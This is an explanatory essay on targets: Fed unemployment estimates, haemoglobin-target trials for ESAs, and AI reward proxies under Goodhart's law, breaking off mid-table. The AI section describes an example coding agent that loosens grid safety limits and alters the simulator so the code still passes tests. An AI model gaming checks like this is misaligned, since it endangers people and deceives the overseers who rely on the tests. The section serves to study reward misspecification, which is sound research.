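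The economist Athanasios Orphanides studied how much this error mattered. In *The Quest for Prosperity Without Inflation* (2003), Orphanides collected the figures that policymakers had at the time and put them into a formula for interest rates that John Taylor had proposed in 1993. Taylor's formula uses output, but a version with unemployment is

interest rate = 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) − (u − u\*).

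With inflation at 4 per cent and unemployment at 5, the formula recommends a rate of 6 per cent if u\* is 4, and 8 per cent if u\* is 6. A central bank that follows the formula but estimates u\* at 4 when it is 6 will set its rate two points too low.

Many economists had believed that Taylor's formula would have prevented the high inflation of the 1970s. Orphanides found that applying it to the figures available then would have led to policy similar to the Fed's. On this account, the Fed overshot because it was aiming at a level of employment that the economy couldn't sustain, and pursuing the same level with more discipline wouldn't have helped.

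Other economists put more of the blame on the Fed's response to inflation. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000) estimated that before 1979 the Fed raised interest rates by less than expected inflation rose, so borrowing costs, adjusted for inflation, fell. Taylor also objected that many economists at the time distrusted the official estimates of how much the economy could produce. Both errors may have contributed, since a central bank that believes millions of people are needlessly out of work has a reason to be slow to raise rates.

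### A cautious level in the 2010s

Forty years later, policymakers made the opposite mistake. The table compares each year's average unemployment rate with the midpoint of policymakers' longer-run estimates from that December, after excluding the most extreme estimates.

| Year | Average unemployment | Estimated longer-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| 2014 | 6.2% | 5.35% |
| 2015 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
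| 2016 | 4.9% | 4.85% |
| 2017 | 4.4% | 4.55% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 4.35% |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With the 2012 estimate of 5.6 per cent, the simple model with a = 0.5 predicts that inflation would rise by almost 3 points between 2015 and 2019. Inflation stayed mostly below 2 per cent. The Fed nevertheless raised interest rates nine times between December 2015 and December 2018, partly to head off the inflation it expected low unemployment to cause. It reversed three of those rises in 2019.

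The usual conclusion is that the sustainable level of unemployment was lower than policymakers had thought. But inflation may also have become less sensitive to unemployment, perhaps because people had come to expect 2 per cent whatever happened. With a at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the predicted rise over those five years is 0.3 points, small enough to miss among the effects of changing oil prices. In that case, the low inflation of the 2010s was weaker evidence about u\* than it seemed.

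Policymakers' estimates of the sustainable level had earlier risen, from 4.9 per cent in February 2009 to 5.6 per cent by November 2011, after two years of unemployment at around 9 per cent or more. A deep recession can raise that level, for example because people who are out of work for years lose skills. Policymakers may also simply have expected the future to look more like the recent past.

A central bank that distrusts its estimate can let unemployment fall and watch for inflation. The Fed did something like this in the late 1990s, when many economists thought that unemployment below about 6 per cent would set off inflation. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent and inflation remained low. The method is risky because interest rates take time to affect prices, so inflation may already be well established when the Fed responds.

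### Deviations and shortfalls

In January 2012 the Fed adopted its first statement on longer-run goals. It set an inflation target of 2 per cent a year, measured by an index of consumer prices, but no target for employment, the other half of its mandate. The statement did mention policymakers' estimates of normal unemployment, most of which lay between 5.2 and 6.0 per cent. The Fed would try to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum, whether employment was too low or too high.

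In August 2020 the Fed changed "deviations" to "shortfalls" in its statement. Under the new wording, low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise interest rates. In 2019, for example, unemployment was 3.7 per cent and the estimated normal level was 4.1 per cent. With inflation at 2 per cent, the formula above gives an interest rate of 4.4 per cent if the Fed responds to deviations, and 4 per cent if it responds only to shortfalls. The Fed also dropped the estimates of normal unemployment from the statement, and decided to let inflation run moderately above 2 per cent for a time after periods when it had been lower.

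Inflation started rising in April 2021, but the Fed did not raise rates until March 2022, when inflation was around 7 per cent and unemployment was under 4. Critics blamed the new strategy for the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) argues that concern for employment may have caused some hesitation at first but should have stopped being a factor by late 2021. It attributes the delay mainly to a mistaken forecast, an error that a central bank with no employment goal could also have made. In June 2021 the Fed's leaders expected 2022 inflation of between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent, and it turned out to be about 6.6 per cent.

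The Fed removed "shortfalls" in August 2025, along with the plan to make up for low inflation. Jerome Powell, then its chair, said the word had never been a promise to ignore a tight labour market. In the new text, the Fed still accepts that employment may sometimes exceed its current estimate of the maximum "without necessarily creating risks to price stability", so the change is smaller than the deletion suggests. Policymakers no longer rule out acting before inflation appears, but they don't have to act whenever employment exceeds their estimate.

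The committee reaffirmed this text unchanged in January 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals"*, 2026). Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May, seems to put more weight on prices than on jobs (Wong and Woods, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment*, 2026). In September the committee raised the federal funds rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. Warsh said that unemployment was low at around 4.1 per cent and that claims for unemployment benefit were "consistent with full employment" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He declined to submit any projections of his own.

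In October the committee left the rate unchanged. Warsh called employment conditions "quite positive" and, according to the Federal Reserve, announced that one meeting in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy. With unemployment so close to the estimated level, the lack of a stated number makes little difference to policy for now. It would matter much more if unemployment rose to 5 per cent while inflation was still above target, because the committee would have to weigh the two goals against each other.

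### Whether to state a number

The main argument for stating a number is accountability. Congress can check whether inflation was 2 per cent and ask why if it wasn't. For employment, the Fed chooses both the policy and the standard, and it can revise the standard when the results disappoint. Between 2009 and 2011, while unemployment was high, the estimated unemployment rate consistent with maximum employment rose, which made the Fed's performance look better than it would have against the old estimate. The revision may well have been honest, but someone outside the Fed would find that hard to verify.

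The Fed says it can choose an inflation rate because monetary policy largely determines inflation over the long run. The maximum level of employment depends mostly on other things, such as the age of the population and the skills employers need. The level also changes and nobody can measure it directly, so the Fed considers a fixed employment goal inappropriate.

The record offers considerable support for this answer. The 4 per cent unemployment goal was probably about 2 points too low when Congress set it in 1978, but it is close to what policymakers now consider normal. A target of 5.6 per cent, set in 2012 and followed, would have been harmful because it was too high. Unemployment in 2019 was 1.9 points lower, equal to about 3 million people in that year's labour force.

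But this argument applies only to a fixed number. The Fed could announce one official estimate each year, explain every revision and later report how far off the estimate was. It already publishes most of the information this would require. The remaining objection is that people tend to treat an official number as a promise, so raising the Fed's estimate of unemployment at maximum employment would look like giving up on people without jobs.

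Stating a number for only one of two goals might also lead the Fed to neglect the other. Some members of the committee feared this in the mid-1990s, when colleagues proposed an inflation target. Alan Blinder, then vice chairman, said there was no evidence that such targets improved the trade-off between inflation and employment. Unemployment later fell to its lowest level in half a century under the 2 per cent target, so the target doesn't prevent high employment. But inflation was low in those years, and the two goals therefore seldom conflicted.

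A bill before Congress, H.R. 5396, would remove the employment goal and leave the Fed with only price stability. A House committee considered it in May 2026. Its supporters argue that the Fed can't affect employment in the long run, though in the Fed's own economic model tight policy can keep employment below its maximum for several years. The bill would make the Fed easier to judge, but policymakers would still have to estimate maximum employment. The Congressional Research Service points out that a central bank concerned only with inflation will still watch employment if it helps to predict inflation.

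## Raising haemoglobin: trials that pushed one measure to different levels

Several large trials have randomly assigned patients to have their haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, raised to one of two levels. This lets doctors compare the effects of different targets directly, which nobody can do for the Fed's employment goal in the 1970s.

Blood tests measure haemoglobin in grams per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. Most healthy adults have between about 12 and 17. People with anaemia have less, and they tire easily and get short of breath.

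A concentration is a ratio, so it can rise in two ways. If a patient has 500 grams of haemoglobin in 50 decilitres of blood, the level is 10 grams per decilitre. Adding 125 grams of haemoglobin without changing the volume raises it to 12.5. Removing 10 decilitres of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, also raises it to 12.5 (500 ÷ 40), but the patient has no more haemoglobin than before. *Association between hemoglobin level and mortality in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* mentions that the Japanese target for dialysis patients applies to blood taken before the first session of the week. This is presumably because dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, also removes fluid.

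Doctors have three main ways to raise haemoglobin. A transfusion supplies someone else's red cells at once. Iron helps patients who have too little of it to make enough haemoglobin. Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), such as epoetin and darbepoetin, are injected versions of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red cells.

### Why doctors aimed for the normal level

Diseased kidneys make too little erythropoietin, so anaemia is common in kidney disease. ESAs replace the missing hormone. Patients with severe anaemia felt better on the drugs and needed fewer transfusions. In observational studies, which record what happens to patients without assigning treatments, those with haemoglobin levels above 12 also had fewer heart problems and died less often.

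The review *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* describes how many doctors inferred that if anaemia does harm and correcting part of it helps, correcting all of it should help more. Kidney specialists acted on this through the 1990s and early 2000s, and their patients' average haemoglobin levels rose year after year, according to the medical news site MDedge.

But the patients with high levels in the observational studies had often reached them because they were less ill, or because a small dose was enough. A high level was assumed to come from something close to a healthy body making its own red cells. Reaching the same level with large injections doesn't reproduce the good health that usually goes with it.

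### Four trials

The table gives each trial's main result as a ratio. A ratio of 1.34 means the bad outcome happened at a 34 per cent higher rate in the group with the higher target. The brackets show the 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference between the groups.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target | Lower target | Main outcome | Ratio |
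|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on dialysis, with heart disease | 13–15 | 9–11 | Death or heart attack | 1.3 (0.9–1.9) |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 | 11.3 | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| CREATE (2006) | 603 not on dialysis | 13–15 | 10.5–11.5 | First of eight kinds of cardiovascular event | 1.28 (0.88–1.89) |
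| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13 | Placebo, with the drug only below 9 | Death or cardiovascular event | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

*The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients* (Besarab, 1998) reported the first of these trials. It compared target haematocrits of 42 and 30 per cent, where haematocrit is the share of blood volume taken up by red cells. The investigators stopped the trial early, after 183 deaths in the higher group and 150 in the lower one. With an interval from 0.9 to 1.9, the result suggested possible harm from the higher target but could have been due to chance.

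The company's report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was more worrying. Coyne (2012) compared it with the 1998 paper in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*. The published interval was so wide because the researchers had adjusted it for repeated looks at the data, which made it equivalent to an ordinary interval of about 99.9 per cent. The FDA report gave a ratio of 1.28, with an ordinary 95 per cent interval of 1.06 to 1.56. For deaths alone, the ratio was 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54). The 1998 paper had also linked higher levels with better physical function, but patients assigned to the higher target hadn't improved more than the others. Coyne thinks publishing these results in 1998 would probably have raised doubts about the drug much sooner. Instead, an American guideline that had recommended 11 to 12 in 2000 later extended the range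 to 13, in the hope of improving quality of life.

CHOIR's investigators expected the higher target to cut the rate of bad outcomes by a quarter. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports that 17.5 per cent of the higher-target group had a bad outcome, against 13.5 per cent of the lower-target group. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups, though the lower-target group did better on one emotional score. The trial has weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, 38 per cent of patients left early without having had a bad outcome, and slightly more of the higher-target group had already had heart bypass surgery. But the drug's sellers funded the trial, and they had no reason to want this result.

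In CREATE, the higher-target group also had more events, 58 against 47, though the trial was too small to rule out chance. Its paper, *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006), gives the ratio as 0.78 (0.53 to 1.14), which evidently compares the lower group with the higher one. The table gives the inverse to match the other trials. More patients in the higher group went on to need dialysis, 127 against 111.

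CREATE is also the best evidence that a normal haemoglobin level makes people feel better. After one year, the higher-target group had improved more on every aspect of quality of life the trial measured. After two years, according to *Reporting of patient-reported outcomes (PROs) in randomized controlled trials of anemia treatments*, the advantage remained only for general health and vitality.

TREAT was the largest trial, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes*, found almost no difference in the main outcome, but 101 patients on the drug had a stroke, against 53 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.68). At 25 weeks, fatigue had improved by 4.2 points on a 52-point scale with the drug and by 2.8 with placebo. Doctors usually count 3 points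 as a difference that matters to a patient, so the average gain of 1.4 points over placebo is small.

Fewer patients had a transfusion on darbepoetin (297) than on placebo (496). Per thousand patients treated for about two and a half years, 97 fewer had a transfusion and 24 more had a stroke, so about four people avoided a transfusion for each extra stroke. Few patients would choose that trade-off, although people waiting for a kidney transplant have a special reason to avoid transfusions, which can make a matching kidney harder to find.

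The trials' results are less consistent for deaths than for cardiovascular harm, but none showed the protection that doctors had expected from higher targets. *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, a British guideline, cites pooled results for patients not on dialysis. Higher targets made no clear difference to mortality but raised the rate of cardiovascular events by 24 per cent (interval 2 to 51 per cent). Most of the data behind both results come from CHOIR and CREATE.

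### The level or the dose

Patients with a higher target ended up with more haemoglobin, but they also received more of the drug. In CHOIR, their levels rose by an average of 2.5, against 1.2 in the lower-target group, and their weekly doses averaged 11,215 units, against 6,276. Either difference could have caused the harm. Blood with more red cells flows less easily, and large amounts of the drug might also affect blood vessels or clotting directly.

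At first sight, the trials seem to show that the higher haemoglobin level itself did not cause the harm. CHOIR's higher-target group averaged only 12.6, which is ordinary for a healthy woman. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients with higher haematocrits died less often within each target group. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) adds that no randomized trial had linked higher levels with more deaths among patients who shared a target. If a normal level were dangerous in itself, we would expect the patients who reached it to do worst.

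Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, reanalysed CHOIR's data to examine this directly. More patients in the higher-target group than in the lower-target group had failed to reach their target after four months and needed high doses. High doses were associated with more deaths, heart attacks, heart failure and strokes, even after adjustment for other differences between patients. Among patients who did reach their target, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk, but this does not establish that 13.5 is safe for anyone who can reach it on a modest dose.

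Patients who respond poorly to the drug are often sicker to begin with. Inflammation, for example, makes bone marrow respond less to erythropoietin and is also a sign of life-threatening illnesses. Doctors raise the dose when patients don't respond. High doses would therefore be associated with more deaths even if the drug were harmless, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

Looking only at patients who reached their target doesn't solve this, because a higher target is harder to reach. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, of whom 600 respond well, 300 moderately and 100 poorly. With the lower target, their risks of a bad outcome are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and aiming for the higher target raises each risk by a third. Good and moderate responders can reach the lower target, but only good responders can reach the higher one.

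| | Bad outcomes, lower target | Bad outcomes, higher target |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 213 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Patients who reached their target | 120 of 900 (13%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |
| Patients who missed it | 40 of 100 (40%) | 133 of 400 (33%) |

The higher target harms everyone in this example, but the harm doesn't show among patients who reached their target. Among those who missed, the higher target even looks safer. Only the first row compares similar groups, because patients were assigned to targets at random, whereas whether they reached their target depended partly on how ill they were. Szczech and colleagues' finding could have arisen in the same way, and they call for new trials to check it.

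Comparing clinics may help, since a clinic's general habits don't depend on how one patient responds. Brookhart and colleagues compared American dialysis clinics using records from 1999 to 2007. HealthDay's *Hematocrit Tied to Anemia Treatment Outcomes in Dialysis* reports that heavier use of ESAs and iron went with lower mortality only where patients' haematocrits were low. If so, the same extra treatment may help a very anaemic patient and harm one who is close to normal, and neither the dose nor the level is a complete answer. Clinics that use more of the drug may also differ in other ways.

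The strokes in TREAT fit neither explanation well. *Stroke in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus, Chronic Kidney Disease* (Skali, Parving and colleagues, 2011) matched each patient who had a stroke with ten similar patients who hadn't. Among those on darbepoetin, the last haemoglobin reading before the stroke averaged 12.3, against 12.5 in the matched patients, and the doses were about the same. The extra strokes also came late in the trial, long after haemoglobin had risen. This is decent evidence against a simple link between stroke and either haemoglobin level or dose, but a comparison among people who all take the drug can't show whether it raises everyone's risk by a similar amount.

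The obvious experiment is to randomly assign patients to doses instead of haemoglobin targets. *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events* (Strippoli, 2010) describes a plan for such a trial in Italy, in which dialysis patients would receive either 4,000 or 18,000 units a week whatever their haemoglobin. *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia* reports that the researchers stopped at 656 of the 2,104 patients they wanted, because the doses in the two groups had moved closer together. Doctors were probably unwilling to leave a dose unchanged while a patient's haemoglobin rose too high or fell too low. The results were inconclusive.

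The cause of the harm is still unknown. A doctor choosing a target for ESA treatment does not need to know it, because a higher target brings both more haemoglobin and more of the drug. But the cause matters to anyone hoping to reach a normal haemoglobin level without ESAs.

### The same level by other means

Like a target for total cholesterol, an exact haemoglobin target doesn't specify how to reach it. The Normal Hematocrit trial used a single drug, but the higher group also received intravenous iron more often, and their dialysis cleaned their blood less well. The British guideline takes account of how haemoglobin is raised by applying its targets only to patients on ESAs, so someone who reaches 13 with iron alone doesn't have to lower it.

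To separate the effect of a haemoglobin level from the effect of how it was reached, researchers need to hold the level fixed and change the method. Trials of a newer group of drugs, the HIF-PH inhibitors, come close to this. When oxygen is short, a protein called hypoxia-inducible factor (HIF) builds up in cells and switches on production of the hormone erythropoietin. Otherwise, an enzyme marks HIF for destruction. The drugs, taken as pills, block this enzyme, so the patient's body makes more erythropoietin.

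The large trials of two of the pills, daprodustat and vadadustat, mostly compared them with an injected ESA and gave both groups the same moderate haemoglobin target. In dialysis patients, deaths, heart attacks and strokes were about as common with either pill as with the injections. In patients not on dialysis, daprodustat again did about as well as the injections, but vadadustat had a ratio of 1.17 (1.01 to 1.36) for these events compared with the injections. How haemoglobin is raised can therefore matter even when the target is the same, though it made no clear difference in most of these comparisons.

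That doesn't settle the dispute over ESAs. Few patients need very large doses to reach moderate targets, so the trials provide little evidence about the effects of such doses. They also didn't test whether a pill can safely raise patients to a normal level. Doctors have drawn the wrong conclusion from a good haemoglobin reading once before. *Patient characteristics and treatment efficacy after switching to hypoxia-inducible factor-prolyl hydroxylase inhibitors*, from May 2026, notes that the pills reliably bring haemoglobin to target but that nobody has firmly shown they prolong life or slow kidney disease.

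### From a target range to a purpose

Until 2011, the instruction on American ESA labels was to achieve and maintain a haemoglobin level of 10 to 12. A committee of outside experts met to advise the FDA on the drugs in October 2010, the year after TREAT appeared (*FDA Recommends More-Conservative Dosing of ESAs*, NEJM, 2011). In June 2011, the agency dropped the range and told doctors to fit the dose to the patient, using the lowest one "sufficient to reduce the need for red blood cell transfusions" (quoted in *FDA Tightens ESA Dosing Recommendations for CKD Anemia*, The Hospitalist).

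The new label also warned of more deaths, strokes and serious heart problems when doctors aimed above 11. BioCentury's *FDA adds more warnings to ESAs* reports that, according to the label, no trial had found a target, dose or dosing strategy that avoids the extra risk. With no safe level to recommend, the FDA asked doctors to use no more of the drug than needed to reduce transfusions, the benefit that the trials had most clearly confirmed.

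A patient on an ESA might have a steady haemoglobin of 9.6 and not have needed a transfusion for a year. Under the old label, the doctor had a reason to raise the dose because 9.6 was below the range. Under the new one, the current dose is enough because the patient is already avoiding transfusions. A patient who responds poorly to the drug gains even more from the change. Trying to reach the range meant repeatedly raising the dose in someone who was probably very ill. The new label gives the doctor no reason to continue once extra drug has stopped preventing transfusions.

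Alongside the purpose, the label kept haemoglobin ceilings of 10 or 11, depending on whether the patient is on dialysis, at which doctors should cut or interrupt the dose. These ceilings are limits rather than targets, and they are useful because doctors can't predict a stroke but can measure haemoglobin with a blood test.

The new wording says to "reduce" transfusions but not by how much, so taken literally, a tiny dose that prevented one transfusion in ten years would satisfy it. It also still depends on the haemoglobin level, because doctors largely use that level to decide when to transfuse. A hospital that transfuses at 8 will need less of the drug to prevent transfusions than one that transfuses at 9. The wording also leaves out patients who never need a transfusion but are too tired to climb the stairs. The FDA can reply that higher targets do little for such patients on average. NEJM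 Clinician describes an analysis of 17 trials with more than 10,000 patients that found no significant gain in quality of life. But in TREAT, 55 per cent of patients on the drug had a worthwhile improvement in fatigue, against 49 per cent on placebo, so a few individuals probably do benefit.

Guidelines elsewhere have kept numerical ranges. In 2012 KDIGO, an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, recommended using ESAs to keep haemoglobin between 9 and 11.5. Japan's 2015 range for dialysis patients is 10 to 12. KDIGO issued a new anaemia guideline in 2026, and Del Vecchio, Cases and colleagues wrote a European commentary on it, *KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline for Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* (2026). According to *Comparative efficacy and safety of methoxy polyethylene glycol-epoetin beta and roxadustat* (August 2026), current guidelines advise doctors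 to monitor each patient's haemoglobin, check iron, avoid correcting anaemia too far, and use both ESAs and the newer pills with care.

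## A reward read outside its designer's range: theorems and a Bayesian remedy

A doctor with a haemoglobin target knows where to stop, but AI designers often give a machine only a direction. They write a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and build an agent that chooses whatever leads to the highest number. A video site might reward its recommendation system for every minute people spend watching. Since no number of minutes counts as enough, this directional instruction amounts to "as much as possible".

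Such a reward is nearly always a proxy. The site's owners may also want viewers to be well informed and glad they visited, but minutes are much easier to count. While the designers test the system, more minutes may well go with happier viewers, but a capable agent can push the proxy far beyond anything they tested.

### Scores too high to trust

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several ways this happens. The one that matters most when an instruction names no amount is extremal failure, in which a correlation that holds in the normal range breaks down beyond it.

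*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with a milder problem, using the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is an imperfect guide, so the tallest candidate probably isn't the best, but a coach can allow for that by expecting a little less of tall players. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between height and ability changes at extreme heights. People tall enough to set records often have health problems that make it difficult to play at all, and a coach who had only seen ordinary tall players would have no data showing this.

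How much damage a misleading score does depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measured score, G is what the principal cares about and ξ is the error. If G and ξ both follow bell curves, each extra point of score still brings some fraction of a point of real value. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of G, the highest scores go with lower values of G.

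Suppose an agent compares several plans and picks the one with the highest score. The plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The score is exact for 99 plans in 100. For the rest, a faulty sensor adds a huge amount that varies from plan to plan.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one score is faulty | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.7 |
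| 100 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten plans helps a lot, but choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand is no better than picking one at random, because the agent has in effect searched for the largest error in the score. It is no worse than random either, because an error in the score doesn't make the plan itself bad. The result can be worse than the starting point only if raising the score uses up something else that people value.

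### What a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which this happens. It has four main assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The reward rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.
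- The agent keeps going until the reward is as high as it can be.

They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could convert some of it into an attribute that the reward counts.

Their main theorem shows that, for any level of value, however low, the agent eventually leaves the person below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. Without this second condition, there is some incomplete reward for which the result does not hold.

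Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), which can't go below zero. Resources allow any combination with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and the true value is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent's reward is x alone. Suppose both start at 3 and the agent gives up beauty only when it has to:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
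| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best possible total is 6.64, with both attributes at 3.32. The agent first gets close to this total by using spare resources. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before, and the last 0.08 units of happiness require giving up a whole unit of beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would keep trading it for happiness until the total was about −5.7. An agent told to raise GDP runs into the same problem once it has exhausted the ordinary means.

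Neth also uses the example against the theorem. If both attributes start at 2, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Pursuing only happiness therefore makes things slightly better, because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem shows that a proxy would do harm if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, but in a particular case they may not be able to. The condition also rules out any measure of value that has a minimum, though proxies can plainly do harm under such a measure.

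Some of these assumptions fit real instructions better than others. Attributes almost always compete for resources, and instructions almost always omit some of them. The assumption that people always want more of everything is less realistic, since nobody wants a photograph to be as bright as possible. An agent that stops after a normal improvement doesn't meet the last assumption, and in the example it would probably stop near the best total.

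Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that requiring the agent to leave every omitted attribute as it found it can prevent the harm. Under that requirement, a suitably chosen reward can't rise without true value rising too. Holding beauty at 3 in Neth's example gives a total of 6.58, close to the best. But it is hard to get the agent to preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Their other remedy is for the person to watch and keep revising the reward. At 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, the person should switch the reward to beauty, because a small loss of happiness now allows a large gain in beauty. Small trades of this kind improve the total until both attributes reach 3.32. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the person's reaction time. If the agent might destroy any amount of beauty for a trace of happiness,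 the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

### Harm that takes competence

The two-attribute agent knows exactly how to turn beauty into happiness. A clumsy one would have done less damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make this the centre of their account. They compare two kinds of ignorance:

- An agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but fairly harmless. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there.
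- An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange everything to suit that reward, with results that are probably terrible for people.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading passes a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a serious blackout, whereas an incompetent agent would have struggled to get even one change accepted.

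Designers can usually fix a loophole like this once they know about it. The question is how much they would have to specify to exclude all such loopholes in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward which keeps a perfectly informed maximizer above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about what the designer wants. V† is the threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true value that results from maximizing the best reward chosen in complete ignorance. For each outcome, consider the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, and let p be the largest of these chances. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

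D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Roughly, D is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe and the σ̄ term can be dropped. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer wants a safe result 90 per cent of the time, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. Then D(0.9 ‖ 0.001) is about 8.5 bits, and the reward needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte, which is no obstacle.

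Marklund and colleagues get impossibly large amounts because they suppose that one outcome for a coding agent (the whole record of what it later observes) might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to pick out a safe one.

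Safe outcomes may be extremely rare among all conceivable records, but most of those records are meaningless noise, so a short rule against noise would exclude nearly all the bad ones. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules, because it assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which all outcomes within a group share the same value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. They accept that this assumption is unlikely ever to hold exactly.

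The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the world, as when someone gives an order once and never revisits it. Another assumption is that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, which isn't true of ordinary requests. The café owner who said "raise our prices" wanted something close to what cafés usually do, and the manager could use that knowledge to work out the amount. The theorem is therefore most worrying for an agent with a fixed reward and no such background knowledge.

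### A moderate amount of pressure

The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They limit the agent by penalizing it for departing from a starting mix of plans, P₀. It chooses the mix P that maximizes

λ × (average proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where D now measures the distance between two whole mixes and λ is the pressure to raise the reward. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × its proxy reward).

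Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 6,000 are ordinary, with a reward and a true value of 0. Another 3,999 are improvements, with a reward and a true value of 1. The last plan exploits a loophole and has a reward of 2 but a true value of −50.

| Pressure λ | Chance of an improvement | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.01% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
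| 3 | 93% | 0.47% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 95% | 3.5% | −0.82 |
| 10 | 15% | 85% | −42.2 |

Every row uses the same reward function. Moderate pressure on it nearly doubles the average value, but strong pressure is disastrous. The average reward rises with each row, so someone who monitored only the reward would see steady progress.

The theorem guarantees that, however little information about the designer's wishes the reward contains, some reward and some pressure above zero will beat the best an ignorant agent can do. Its only substantial condition is that some of the starting plans may turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward a designer actually wrote is one of the good ones, or give the size of the gain or the pressure at which it peaks.

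Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to accept a limit on optimization. Without the breaking point, it is also hard to know where to set that limit, but a designer can err on the low side, for example by staying within a range people have already observed. AI developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce the good the system can do.

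### Rewards that pass a test

Developers could instead test how well an agent's values match people's and deploy it only if the match is close. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* when a disastrous agent could pass such a test. They call an agent's values catastrophic if the average human value of the result falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit.

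Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
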